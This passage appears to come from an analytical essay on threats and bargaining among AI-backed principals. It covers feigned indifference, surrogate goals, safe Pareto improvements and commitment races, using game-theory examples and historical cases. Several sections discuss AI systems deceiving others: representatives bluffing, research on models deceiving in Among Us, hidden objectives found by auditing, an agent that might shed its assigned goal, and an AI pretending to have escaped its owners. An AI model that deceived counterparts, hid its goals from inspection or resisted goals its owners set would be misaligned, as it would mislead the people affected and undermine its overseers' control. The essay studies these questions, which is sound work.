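Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to start from. He adds that a large majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority, because it can stop the minority instead. Societies deal with most extortionists this way, and a majority with 99 per cent of the world's resources could fund a great many police. But the police have to find the extortionist before his weapon is ready. Once he can release a plague within minutes, trying to arrest him may prompt him to release it. A group planning a surprise attack also has a strong reason to hide, and its victims can't copy the strategy if the first strike kills them.

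Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, raised another objection in the comments on the essay. He thought people might not understand an AI's subtler strategies well enough to copy them, especially if their own AI systems deferred to their mistakes. Christiano replied that these systems would know as much as unaligned ones about which resources were worth having.

### Can goodness compete?

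The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the problem in a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?" He separated labour from the values that direct it and from the things that people value. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard does the work, the parent's love for the children directs it, and the children are what the parent values. AI systems could take over all the work and still serve human values, which would make the human side as clever and tireless as its rivals. But a better guard doesn't make the children less fragile. Carlsmith therefore counts the need to protect frail biological humans among the disadvantages that good values might have even if AI systems do exactly what people want.

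His main worry is about "locust-like" values, an extreme form of growth maximizing in which an actor wants to consume resources as fast as possible and has no other use for them. He compares a locust with a paperclip maximizer in a race to colonise the universe. If both sides are wasting most of what they capture, the paperclip maximizer will gladly agree to slow down, because it needs the material for paperclips. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, and it has no reason to agree to stop. The more a growth maximizer resembles a locust, the less it minds the waste from carrying out a threat.

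Like Christiano, Carlsmith proposes preventing such actors from arising or growing strong. He admits that this could require frightening amounts of control, such as limits on reproduction, technology or the settlement of space, and that a government with these powers might become totalitarian. One reader replied that there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier than attack in space, so leaving locusts alone might lose only about a fifth of the future's value. That is a guess about wars between galaxies, and it offers little reassurance about missile attacks on cities.

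### Wei Dai's button

Wei Dai devised a small game, which at most one player can win, to show how the player who cares more can lose even when both have the same moves.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would like to win but would be nearly as happy if B won. B cares only about winning, so if it can't win, it doesn't care whether A loses too.

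A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. If A surrenders, B wins. If A presses, there is a 60 per cent chance that A wins and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three choices, and pressing gives B the same 60 per cent chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

If B gets the button, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, to B, and passing is worth 1.5, so B presses. A can predict this. For A, passing is worth 1.2, because it gives a 60 per cent chance that B wins, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore does best to surrender at once, and B wins without pressing the button. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply, because the payoffs add up to 3, 5 or 0 depending on the outcome.

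Suppose A persuades B that it also cares only about winning. If A then passes, B still compares 1.8 with 1.5. Neither number depends on what A wants, because A has no more decisions to make. B presses as before, so A should still surrender, and the pretence doesn't help it. If A really cared only about winning, it would press the button straight away, since 1.8 is better than the zero it would get from surrendering.

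Pretence could help if the two players could negotiate first. Suppose A proposes a binding lottery that gives A a 70 per cent chance of winning and B a 30 per cent chance. If B knows A's true payoffs, it will refuse and wait for A to surrender. But if B thinks A cares only about winning, it will expect A to press the button and leave it with nothing, so it should accept the lottery, which is worth 0.9 to it. A would then get 2.7 instead of 2. A couldn't propose an even lottery without revealing that it was pretending, because a player who cared only about winning would rather press the button. So pretence is useful only when the rival has a choice that depends on its beliefs, and when the pretender makes the demands that a truly indifferent player would make.

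Some researchers think the game is a poor guide to the distant future. They argue that once people can build AI systems that serve them, most competition will be over a roughly fixed stock of resources, as in Taylor's games. Wei Dai answers that the possibility of a destructive war is enough to give an advantage to whoever is more willing to start one. He seems to be right about threats, since carrying out a threat to destroy resources would shrink the stock.

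### What imitation would require

The case for imitating a growth maximizer depends on three premises:

1. The rival's leverage comes from its beliefs about what people value.
2. People can change those beliefs.
3. People, or the AI systems that act for them, can stay in character while the rival threatens what they love.

The premise about leverage fails in Wei Dai's game, but it holds for many ordinary threats. Suppose the rival in the running example threatens to attack a city, and production accounts for 20 of the 100 at stake and the people for 80. A growth maximizer would lose only 20, so it would never give up 30 to prevent the attack, and the rival would expect the same of a principal who passed for one. But if the rival threatened power stations worth 60 to anybody, the critical risk would be 0.5 whether or not the principal cared about the people, so the pretence would not help.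 It would also be useless against a rival that wanted the city's land and would attack anyway.

Changing the rival's beliefs would be much harder. People have recorded what they love for thousands of years, in prayers, wills, novels and laws against murder. Any AI system trained on human writing has learned from much of this record, and nobody can withdraw it.

People also reveal what they value by protecting it. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Tobias Baumann points out that observers learn about an agent's values largely from its behaviour. Someone who keeps taking steps to avoid death evidently wants to live. Some protection doesn't reveal whether an agent cares about anything besides growth, because a growth maximizer would also guard its factories and keep its best engineers healthy. Spending on hospices, nature reserves and shelters for retired people is harder to explain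 as an investment.

A principal could stop building shelters to seem indifferent, but this would leave people exposed and might not convince anyone. Suppose the rival starts out thinking that 1 per cent of human principals are truly indifferent. It expects 90 per cent of caring principals to build shelters, but only 5 per cent of indifferent ones. If it sees no shelters, its estimate that this principal is indifferent rises to about 9 per cent, far short of the 75 per cent that the pretender needed in the earlier example. The estimate stays low mostly because it starts so low, since few people are truly indifferent.

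If rivals knew of AI systems that had really escaped from their owners and now wanted only to grow, another system might do better to pretend to be one of them. It would then have to stop doing anything that obviously served its owner. Other people might also take the story seriously and try to shut it down.

The last premise is about what happens under pressure. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that a threatener can carry out part of a threat to show that he is committed to the rest. A small attack also tests the target, as a small injury to a hostage does. If the rival cuts the power to one hospital, it can see whether the principal sends generators, offers to talk or does nothing. If a caring principal hides its reaction half the time, like the father in the kidnapping example, a rival that is at first 1 per cent sure the principal is indifferent would need to see nine attacks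 in a row without a reaction before it was more than 75 per cent sure.

### What AI representatives change

An AI representative could keep its composure much better than a person, but this would make its composure less convincing. If the rival knows that a caring principal's representative hides its concern 90 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the rival learns very little from each calm response and would need 55 of them to be convinced, instead of nine. If the representative never slipped, no number would be enough, and the rival would have to rely on other evidence, such as what the principal protects, who gives the representative its instructions, and what is going on inside the representative.

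Language models can bluff. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, they sent misleading signals without being told to. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play a game in which impostors hide among a spaceship's crew. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, were much better at deceiving others than at detecting deception. If the same is true in bargaining, a representative that bluffs has an advantage over a rival that can judge it only by its words.

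But the same researchers could detect lies quite well by examining the models' internal activity. Their method scored a deceptive statement as more suspicious than an honest one over 95 per cent of the time. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a goal that it would not reveal, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden goal. They could study the model's inner workings and training data, while the team that failed could only question the model and read its answers.

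A rival that can only talk to the principal's representative may thus be unable to expose the pretense, while one that steals a copy of the representative would have a much better chance. The rival could also ask to inspect the representative before negotiating. A principal with something to hide would have to refuse, which would make the rival suspicious. But neither experiment involved an AI that was concealing its principal's feelings, and the model might not contain any record of them.

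Developers' rules could also prevent a model from feigning indifference. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be honest with the other party in a negotiation, though without representing that party's interests. A model that followed this rule could decline to discuss what its owner loves, but it could not say that its owner wouldn't miss a city. Declining would do little good against a rival that already thought the owner was 99 per cent likely to care. The owner could use a model with looser rules instead, but a representative known for honesty has a great advantage because the rival can believe it when it describes a real commitment.

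### Sending someone who really doesn't care

Schelling described a way to gain from indifference without feigning it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, he observed that a bargainer can use an agent with different incentives. A driver's insurance company can threaten to sue more credibly than the driver can, because it must consider its reputation in later cases. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he remarked that extortionists similarly use thugs and sadists because victims believe such people will do things their employer might be unwilling to do.

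A human-centered principal could likewise send an AI agent that valued the city only for its production. The agent would refuse to pay 30 and wouldn't have to lie about its reasons. A rival that understood this would have nothing to gain from threatening the agent.

The rival might threaten the owner instead. If the owner can order the agent to pay, the critical risk that matters is still the owner's 0.3. To benefit from the agent's indifference, the owner would have to give up the power to overrule the agent and make sure the rival knew it. The agent would then be free to let the city burn, and it would no longer be serving its owner faithfully, which was supposed to be the human side's great advantage.

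### Giving the rival something else to threaten

Baumann suggests a way to use agents with strange goals without anyone having to deny that they care. An owner gives an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that is pointless in itself, in the hope that rivals will threaten that goal instead of what the owner loves. In his example in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears death threats, so she changes her goals to also care intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can now demand her money by threatening to make one.

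Suppose that the principal's agent hates the sphere as much as it would hate losing the city, and that making the sphere would cost the rival as much as attacking the city. If the rival's threat has a credibility of 0.4, the agent pays 30, just as it would have paid to save the city. If the credibility is 0.2, the agent refuses, and one time in five the rival makes the sphere and leaves the city intact. Without the surrogate goal, the principal would have lost 20 on average by refusing.

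A surrogate goal therefore doesn't save its owner from paying or stop extortionists from profiting. Baumann sees an advantage in leaving the rival's prospects unchanged. A target that makes itself harder to threaten gives extortionists a reason to punish it, and they would do so by harming something it really values. Someone who feigns indifference runs this risk, because the pretence takes away the rival's leverage. If the surrogate goal is equally easy to threaten, the rival loses nothing by accepting it.

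The goal must concern something that hardly ever occurs, or matter only when somebody makes a threat, so that the agent doesn't waste time hunting for platinum. It must also be separate from the owner's real concerns. "Prevent murder" would be a bad choice for Alice, because killing her would violate both goals. Baumann prefers a goal that can be violated to any degree, such as one under which larger spheres are worse. A rival that wanted to raise the stakes could then make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

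Credibility is again a problem, because the agent protects its owner's city every day but never acts to prevent platinum spheres. A rival that judges by behaviour will believe that the agent cares about the city and doubt that it cares about spheres. The agent could spend money on preventing spheres to prove its sincerity, but that money would be wasted. The rival may also know that attacking the city would cost it less than the owner expects. Baumann's remedy is to make the surrogate goal somewhat easier to threaten than the real one, but the owner will then pay extortionists more often.

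An owner who has really given an agent a surrogate goal, such as hating platinum spheres, wants the rival to inspect it, whereas inspection would ruin a bluff. Baumann suggests that a rival might run an accurate simulation of the agent, or that developers might make their systems' goals visible to everyone. The owner also doesn't need a population of genuine sphere-haters for the agent to blend in with, because the agent really does hate the spheres.

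### Agreements that are better however the conflict ends

Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the idea in 2022 with safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe one does this however the original conflict would have gone, so the parties needn't agree on who would have won. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that the representatives in Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework can act on goals that differ from their owners' preferences. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends the idea to bargaining programs that can renegotiate. If their original choices would lead to a wasteful clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both sides.

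*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on chicken. Player 2 has an extra option, conceding, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never normally concede, because swerving is always better for him. Before playing, the two sign a binding agreement to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, reveal the papers simultaneously, and do whatever the agreement prescribes for that combination. The table gives Player 1's payoff first.

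| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

When Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", for example, Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays him 3 of the resulting 8. When both write "dare", they draw lots to decide whether they crash (with probability 5/12) or both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the relative incentives to dare and swerve are unchanged. The players should therefore choose as they would have in the original game, and neither can end up worse off.

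A growth maximizer would have a reason to sign an agreement like this because it gains too, but it has no such reason to go along with feigned indifference. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that if the players can sell outsiders a contract tied to the result, safe improvements exist in nearly every game in which one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss. However, both sides must be able to bind themselves in advance, and the argument depends on the assumption that they will play the new game the way they would have played the old one.

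### Whether the agent and its owner will go along

An agent with a surrogate goal has to take a harmless threat as seriously as a harmful one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to get language models to do this. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens an agent's owner, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless one that is equally expensive to carry out. For instance, a competitor might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the owner's business, or to burn $100.

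A model might refuse to give in to a harmless surrogate threat because it is harmless. To avoid this, the researchers split the task into three separate conversations. In the first, the model decides whether it is facing a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrites the threat as the corresponding ordinary one. In the third, it responds to the rewritten threat without seeing the original. This worked about as well as fine-tuning (training a model further on examples), and both worked much better than simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal. The three-conversation method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

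The results show that developers can make a model respond similarly to the two kinds of threat, at least when its only choices are to give in or refuse. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which was already several years old. The study also tested only the agent's responses, so it provides little evidence about whether a real extortionist would switch to burning his own money.

An owner who can overrule the agent creates the same difficulty, and it is harder to fix. Suppose the rival threatens to make the sphere, with a credibility of 0.4, and the agent is about to pay 30. The owner knows that the sphere is harmless and would save 30 by telling the agent to refuse. A rival that expects this will threaten the city instead. The owner would be better off without the power to intervene, but will be strongly tempted to use it whenever the agent is about to pay to prevent the sphere.

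The agent may also want to escape the arrangement. An agent that hates the sphere has a reason to stop caring about it, so that nobody can use it against the agent, or to protect this surrogate goal with another one. Baumann suggests making the agent value keeping its new goals, though he admits that it isn't clear how. An owner might try to give up control only over threats. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult, and the rival would have to make sure that the owner had no hidden way to switch the agent off.

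## What the pretence could cost

A principal with no surrogate goal and no binding agreement may have to choose between paying and pretending not to care. In the running example, the owner has 100 and the threatener demands 30, so paying leaves 70. Let b be the probability that the threatener believes the pretence and goes away, leaving the owner with all 100.

A threatener who doubts the pretence can do a little damage and watch what happens. Suppose he destroys 20, and the owner then drops the act and pays, which leaves 50. The bluff is worth 100b + 50(1 − b), or 50 + 50b, on average. This is more than 70 only when b is above 0.4. If the doubter carries out the whole threat instead, a failed bluff leaves nothing and bluffing is worth 100b, so b has to be above 0.7. In general, if a failed bluff leaves f, bluffing beats paying when:

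b > (70 − f) / (100 − f)

Both figures assume that a doubter always acts. If he carries out the whole threat only with probability p, a failed bluff leaves the owner with 100(1 − p) on average, and b must be above 1 − 0.3/p. This threshold is again 0.4 when p is 0.5. It falls to zero when p is 0.3, the owner's critical risk, because the owner would then do as well by openly refusing as by paying and would have no need to pretend.

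### Repeated tests and irreplaceable things

Some threateners will not believe a show of indifference until they have tested it. If the threatener always destroys 20 first, a successful bluff leaves 80, and b has to be above two-thirds for bluffing to be worthwhile. If he needs two tests, even a bluff that is sure to work leaves only 60, so the owner should have paid. The rival that began almost certain that the principal cared needed to see nine calm responses. Even if each of those attacks destroyed only 4, the total loss would be 36, more than the 30 the rival had demanded.

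An owner can reach losses like these through a series of reasonable decisions. After one test, paying leaves 50. Holding out leaves 80 if the threatener is now convinced, or 30 if he runs another test and the owner then pays. Holding out is again better when b is above 0.4, because the first 20 is lost whether or not the owner pays. An owner who puts b at 0.5 each time will therefore keep holding out, and one time in four will have lost 40 after two tests and still face the demand.

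Tests also do more harm to an owner who loves what a growth maximizer would ignore. In the earlier example, production accounted for 20 of a city's value and its people for 80. If a fifth of the city were wrecked, a growth maximizer would lose 4 and the real owner 20. If the owner could repair half the damage, the loss would be only 10 and b would need to be above 0.25. But nobody can bring back the dead. And if losing the whole city counted as −100 instead of 0, the 0.7 threshold would rise to 0.85. The owner of one city also can't rely on gains and losses averaging out, as a shop chain that bluffs its suppliers every month can.

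### When the rival believes it

A rival that thinks nobody values a city has little reason to spare it, just as a captor who believes a father's show of indifference has little reason to spare the child. This doesn't matter if the rival's only use for the city is as a hostage, but a growth maximizer may want the land, the metal or the power supply.

Suppose the rival would gain 25 by clearing the city and using the site, after paying for the attack. If it knows that the owner values the city at 100, it can demand 30 to leave the city alone, which is better for both of them than an attack. If the pretence works and the rival thinks the owner values the city at only 20, for its production, it expects no offer as high as 25, so it clears the site and the owner loses 100. If the rival's gain were only 10, the pretence would help the owner, since the rival would settle for between 10 and 20.

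A growth maximizer will therefore consume something when its net gain from doing so exceeds what it thinks anyone would pay to save it. The pretence can also raise that net gain, because a rival expects less resistance from people who don't seem to care. If a convinced rival has more than a 30 per cent chance of consuming the city, bluffing is worse than paying, even if the rival is certain to believe the bluff.

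Captors have long treated prisoners according to what someone would pay for them. The National (2023) describes ancient captors who often held high-ranking prisoners for ransom but gave ordinary soldiers little consideration. Feudal Japan had no custom of ransoming prisoners of war, and most could expect summary execution. Captors also enslaved prisoners, which is close to what a growth maximizer would do with a city that nobody seemed to want back.

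An owner could reduce the danger by promising to defend all its territory as a matter of principle. A rival would then expect a hard fight for the city without learning how much the owner loved the people in it. But the owner would have to pay for the defences.

### Allies, citizens and missing shelters

The people of the city will also hear their protector call them expendable. The protector could privately tell them the truth, but a secret shared with a whole city will probably leak, since even Trump's private instruction to his negotiators did.

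Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, describe a similar problem for leaders who act mad. If a leader consults his allies, they can veto or weaken the plan, and someone is more likely to expose the bluff. If he leaves them out, they may try to restrain him when they find out. Late in 1950, after China entered the Korean War, President Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out nuclear weapons. Four days later Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, came to Washington uninvited to talk him out of using them. Truman eventually promised not to do so without consulting Britain. The State Department also stopped Curtis LeMay, the head of the nuclear bomber force, from visiting Korea because it thought the trip would look too provocative.

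Trump had the same problem over North Korea in 2017. His defence secretary, James Mattis, said in Seoul that the American goal "is not war", to reassure an ally that expected to suffer if war came. South Korean diplomats later arranged the Singapore summit. An owner who disowned a city would face even more pressure to reassure people, and the rival would learn from every reassurance that the owner cared.

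Seitz and Talmadge chose these cases to illustrate an argument, so the cases show that allies can hinder threats but not how often they do. None involves a government that pretended not to value an ally. That pretence would probably do more lasting damage, because the ally would have to wonder whether the government meant it.

Citizens are also hard to keep quiet. Schwartz found that leaders who seem mad lose support at home, and leaders who seem not to care about their own people may well lose more. Within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022, the families of captured Ukrainian soldiers were lobbying Kyiv to include their relatives in prisoner exchanges. A government that wanted Russia to think it didn't care about those soldiers would have had to ignore their families in public.

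If a bluff loses the player support, the belief b must be higher for bluffing to be better than paying. Suppose allies and citizens withdraw help worth 10, whether or not the rival is convinced. The bluff then leaves 90 if it works and 40 if it fails after one test, so it is better than paying only if b is above 0.6, instead of 0.4. If the lost help is worth 30 or more, bluffing isn't better than paying at any value of b.

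The owner may also have to leave the city unprotected to maintain the pretence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a flood or an enemy other than the rival will destroy the city, and that shelters would save half its value. Without shelters, the owner loses an extra 2.5 a year on average, before counting the savings from not building them. Over 12 years the average loss adds up to 30, as much as the demand, even if the rival never makes a threat.

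### When both sides look reckless

In June 1961 President Kennedy told Khrushchev in Vienna that a nuclear exchange would kill seventy million people in ten minutes. Kennedy later said that Khrushchev "just looked at me as if to say, 'So what?'" According to Seitz and Talmadge, such behaviour only made Kennedy more determined. Khrushchev then ordered his scientists to build and test the largest nuclear bomb ever made, as a threat to back his demand that the West leave West Berlin. By the time they tested it in late October, he had given up that demand and walled off West Berlin instead.

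Khrushchev's earlier signals had also failed to get through. At the start of the Berlin crisis in 1958, he moved medium-range missiles to bases near the city, but American intelligence largely missed them and learned the full extent of the deployment only much later. A leader who thinks his opponent has seen a warning and ignored it may decide to send a stronger one.

Even an act that nobody believes can cause an accident. Nixon's 1969 alert led the bomber force to relax some of its peacetime safety rules, and the lapses included a near-accident with a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons. An explosion during an unexplained alert would have been easy to mistake for an attack. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) also mentions some evidence that Soviet leaders took the alert as a warning about their border conflict with China.

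Fortune's critique adds that acting mad works only when it is exceptional. Nixon could look dangerous because the American government usually looked orderly. When both sides constantly make wild threats, neither can easily tell which ones matter. In the interview with Kellogg Insight, Sandeep Baliga separates games of escalation from games of deterrence and says each calls for a different response. Fear is useful if it makes an opponent back off, but dangerous if it makes him strike or arm himself.

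Two drivers in a game of chicken can crash even if each knows that the other is only pretending not to mind a collision, because each expects the other to swerve. With the payoffs used earlier, each should drive on if he thinks the other is less than 10 per cent likely to do so. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* uses this kind of miscoordination to explain how rational agents could end up in a fight that leaves both worse off. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things that people can.) If the two sides can wait instead of crashing immediately, they may end up in a war of attrition, and any harm to a hostage continues while they wait.

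Clifton also lists private information among the causes of conflict. If A can't tell how willing B is to fight, A may gamble that B will give in. AI systems might solve this by letting rivals inspect copies of them, but a system that is pretending has to refuse because inspection would expose it. The pretence therefore leaves in place a cause of the conflict it is meant to prevent.

### Commitment races

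AI systems may be able to bind themselves by changing their own code, much as Kahn's driver did by throwing away his steering wheel. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit themselves as early as possible. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to a threat that it knows the other side can't withdraw. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, but it then has to choose while it still knows very little.

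In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each decide to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above what Nash's rule allows as bullying, while the other applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Years later they meet and go to war. The gap between the rules may be small. In the tariff example, when the country dislikes risk and the EU doesn't, Nash's rule gives a tariff of 0.33. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives both sides the same fraction of the best payoff each could hope for, gives a tariff of about 0.38. Two AIs could fight over a gap of five percentage points because each had promised itself never to accept a deal it considered unfair.

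Kokotajlo argues that this might happen more among AGIs than among people because AGIs could make lasting commitments by editing their code, some might be hard to retaliate against, and they might care less about their reputations. He described his claims as "weakly held", though in 2020 he added that the problem was among the most important to think about. The argument is about systems that don't yet exist, and nobody has observed such a race.

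In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives a simpler version in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Under one proposed remedy, both sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A rival may refuse because it fears that a less destructive war will encourage bigger demands. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent could address this fear by showing that its demands don't depend on whether the rival takes part.

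Clifton points out that better technology for keeping promises could make agents commit to threats more often and increase the total harm. The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution, but in April 2025 its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The author still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster.

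Feigned indifference is useless against a rival that has already bound itself to carry out its threat, because the rival can't back down even if it believes the act. Automation makes such rivals more likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives governments a reason to delegate threats to AI agents. A false alarm in a nuclear submarine could then start a war without any human deciding to.

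### When bluffing is still worth it

The best argument for bluffing is that a country that gives in may end up conceding far more than was first demanded. Canada agreed to replace NAFTA in Trump's first term, but Seitz and Talmadge point out that he later reopened the dispute, even though his own government had negotiated the new agreement.

Suppose each payment of 30 has an even chance of bringing another demand for 30. The owner then pays 60 on average and keeps 40 instead of 70. If a threatener who doubts the pretence destroys 20 and the owner then starts paying, a bluff beats paying when b is above 0.25, down from 0.4. If the doubter carries out the whole threat, the threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.4. These figures assume that a threatener who believes the pretence never comes back.

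The pretence can also lower the threatener's demand if it only makes him unsure how much the owner would pay. If the threat has a credibility of 0.4, the owner should be willing to pay up to 40, and a threatener who knows this can ask for nearly that much. Suppose instead that he thinks the owner's limit could be anything from 0 to 40, with every figure equally likely. A demand for x then succeeds with probability 1 − x/40 and earns him x(1 − x/40) on average. This is highest when x is 20, about half what he could ask for if he knew the limit was 40. If each refusal also costs him 10, his best demand falls to 15.

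Real ransoms provide some evidence that feigning indifference can work. *Pirates of the Mediterranean* (Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy, 2018) studied thousands of captives ransomed from Barbary pirates between 1575 and 1692. Delays in negotiation reduced the ransoms, and much of the reduction seems to have come from what the delay signalled to the captors. This is better evidence for bluffing than the famous stories, which rest on a few memorable successes. But the captives remained imprisoned during the delay, and their captors were in the business of selling people back, so they would usually haggle. A growth maximizer that wants the site may not bother to negotiate.

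Bluffing is therefore most likely to be worthwhile under these conditions:

1. Paying would bring more demands, from the same threatener or from others.
2. The threatener can't gain much by destroying the thing or using it himself.
3. The owner can repair any damage he does as a test.
4. The owner can still give in before he carries out the whole threat.
5. The people who depend on the owner won't hear the pretence, or won't be hurt by it.

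A house buyer who feigns indifference to the price usually meets the last four conditions, and has so little to lose that the first hardly matters. A principal who claims not to care about a city may meet only the first, and even that condition could fail if AI systems can make binding promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data. Similarly, a rival that could bind itself never to make another demand would give the principal a better reason to give in.

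An owner worried about repeated demands can also refuse without claiming not to care. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests publicly announcing that one will never give in, as the United States does with ransom demands from terrorists, so that paying would damage one's credibility. This is still hard on the people at risk, who hear that their protector won't pay, but they aren't told that they are worthless. Like a bluff, the policy can fail if the threatener tests it, as J. Paul Getty's did.
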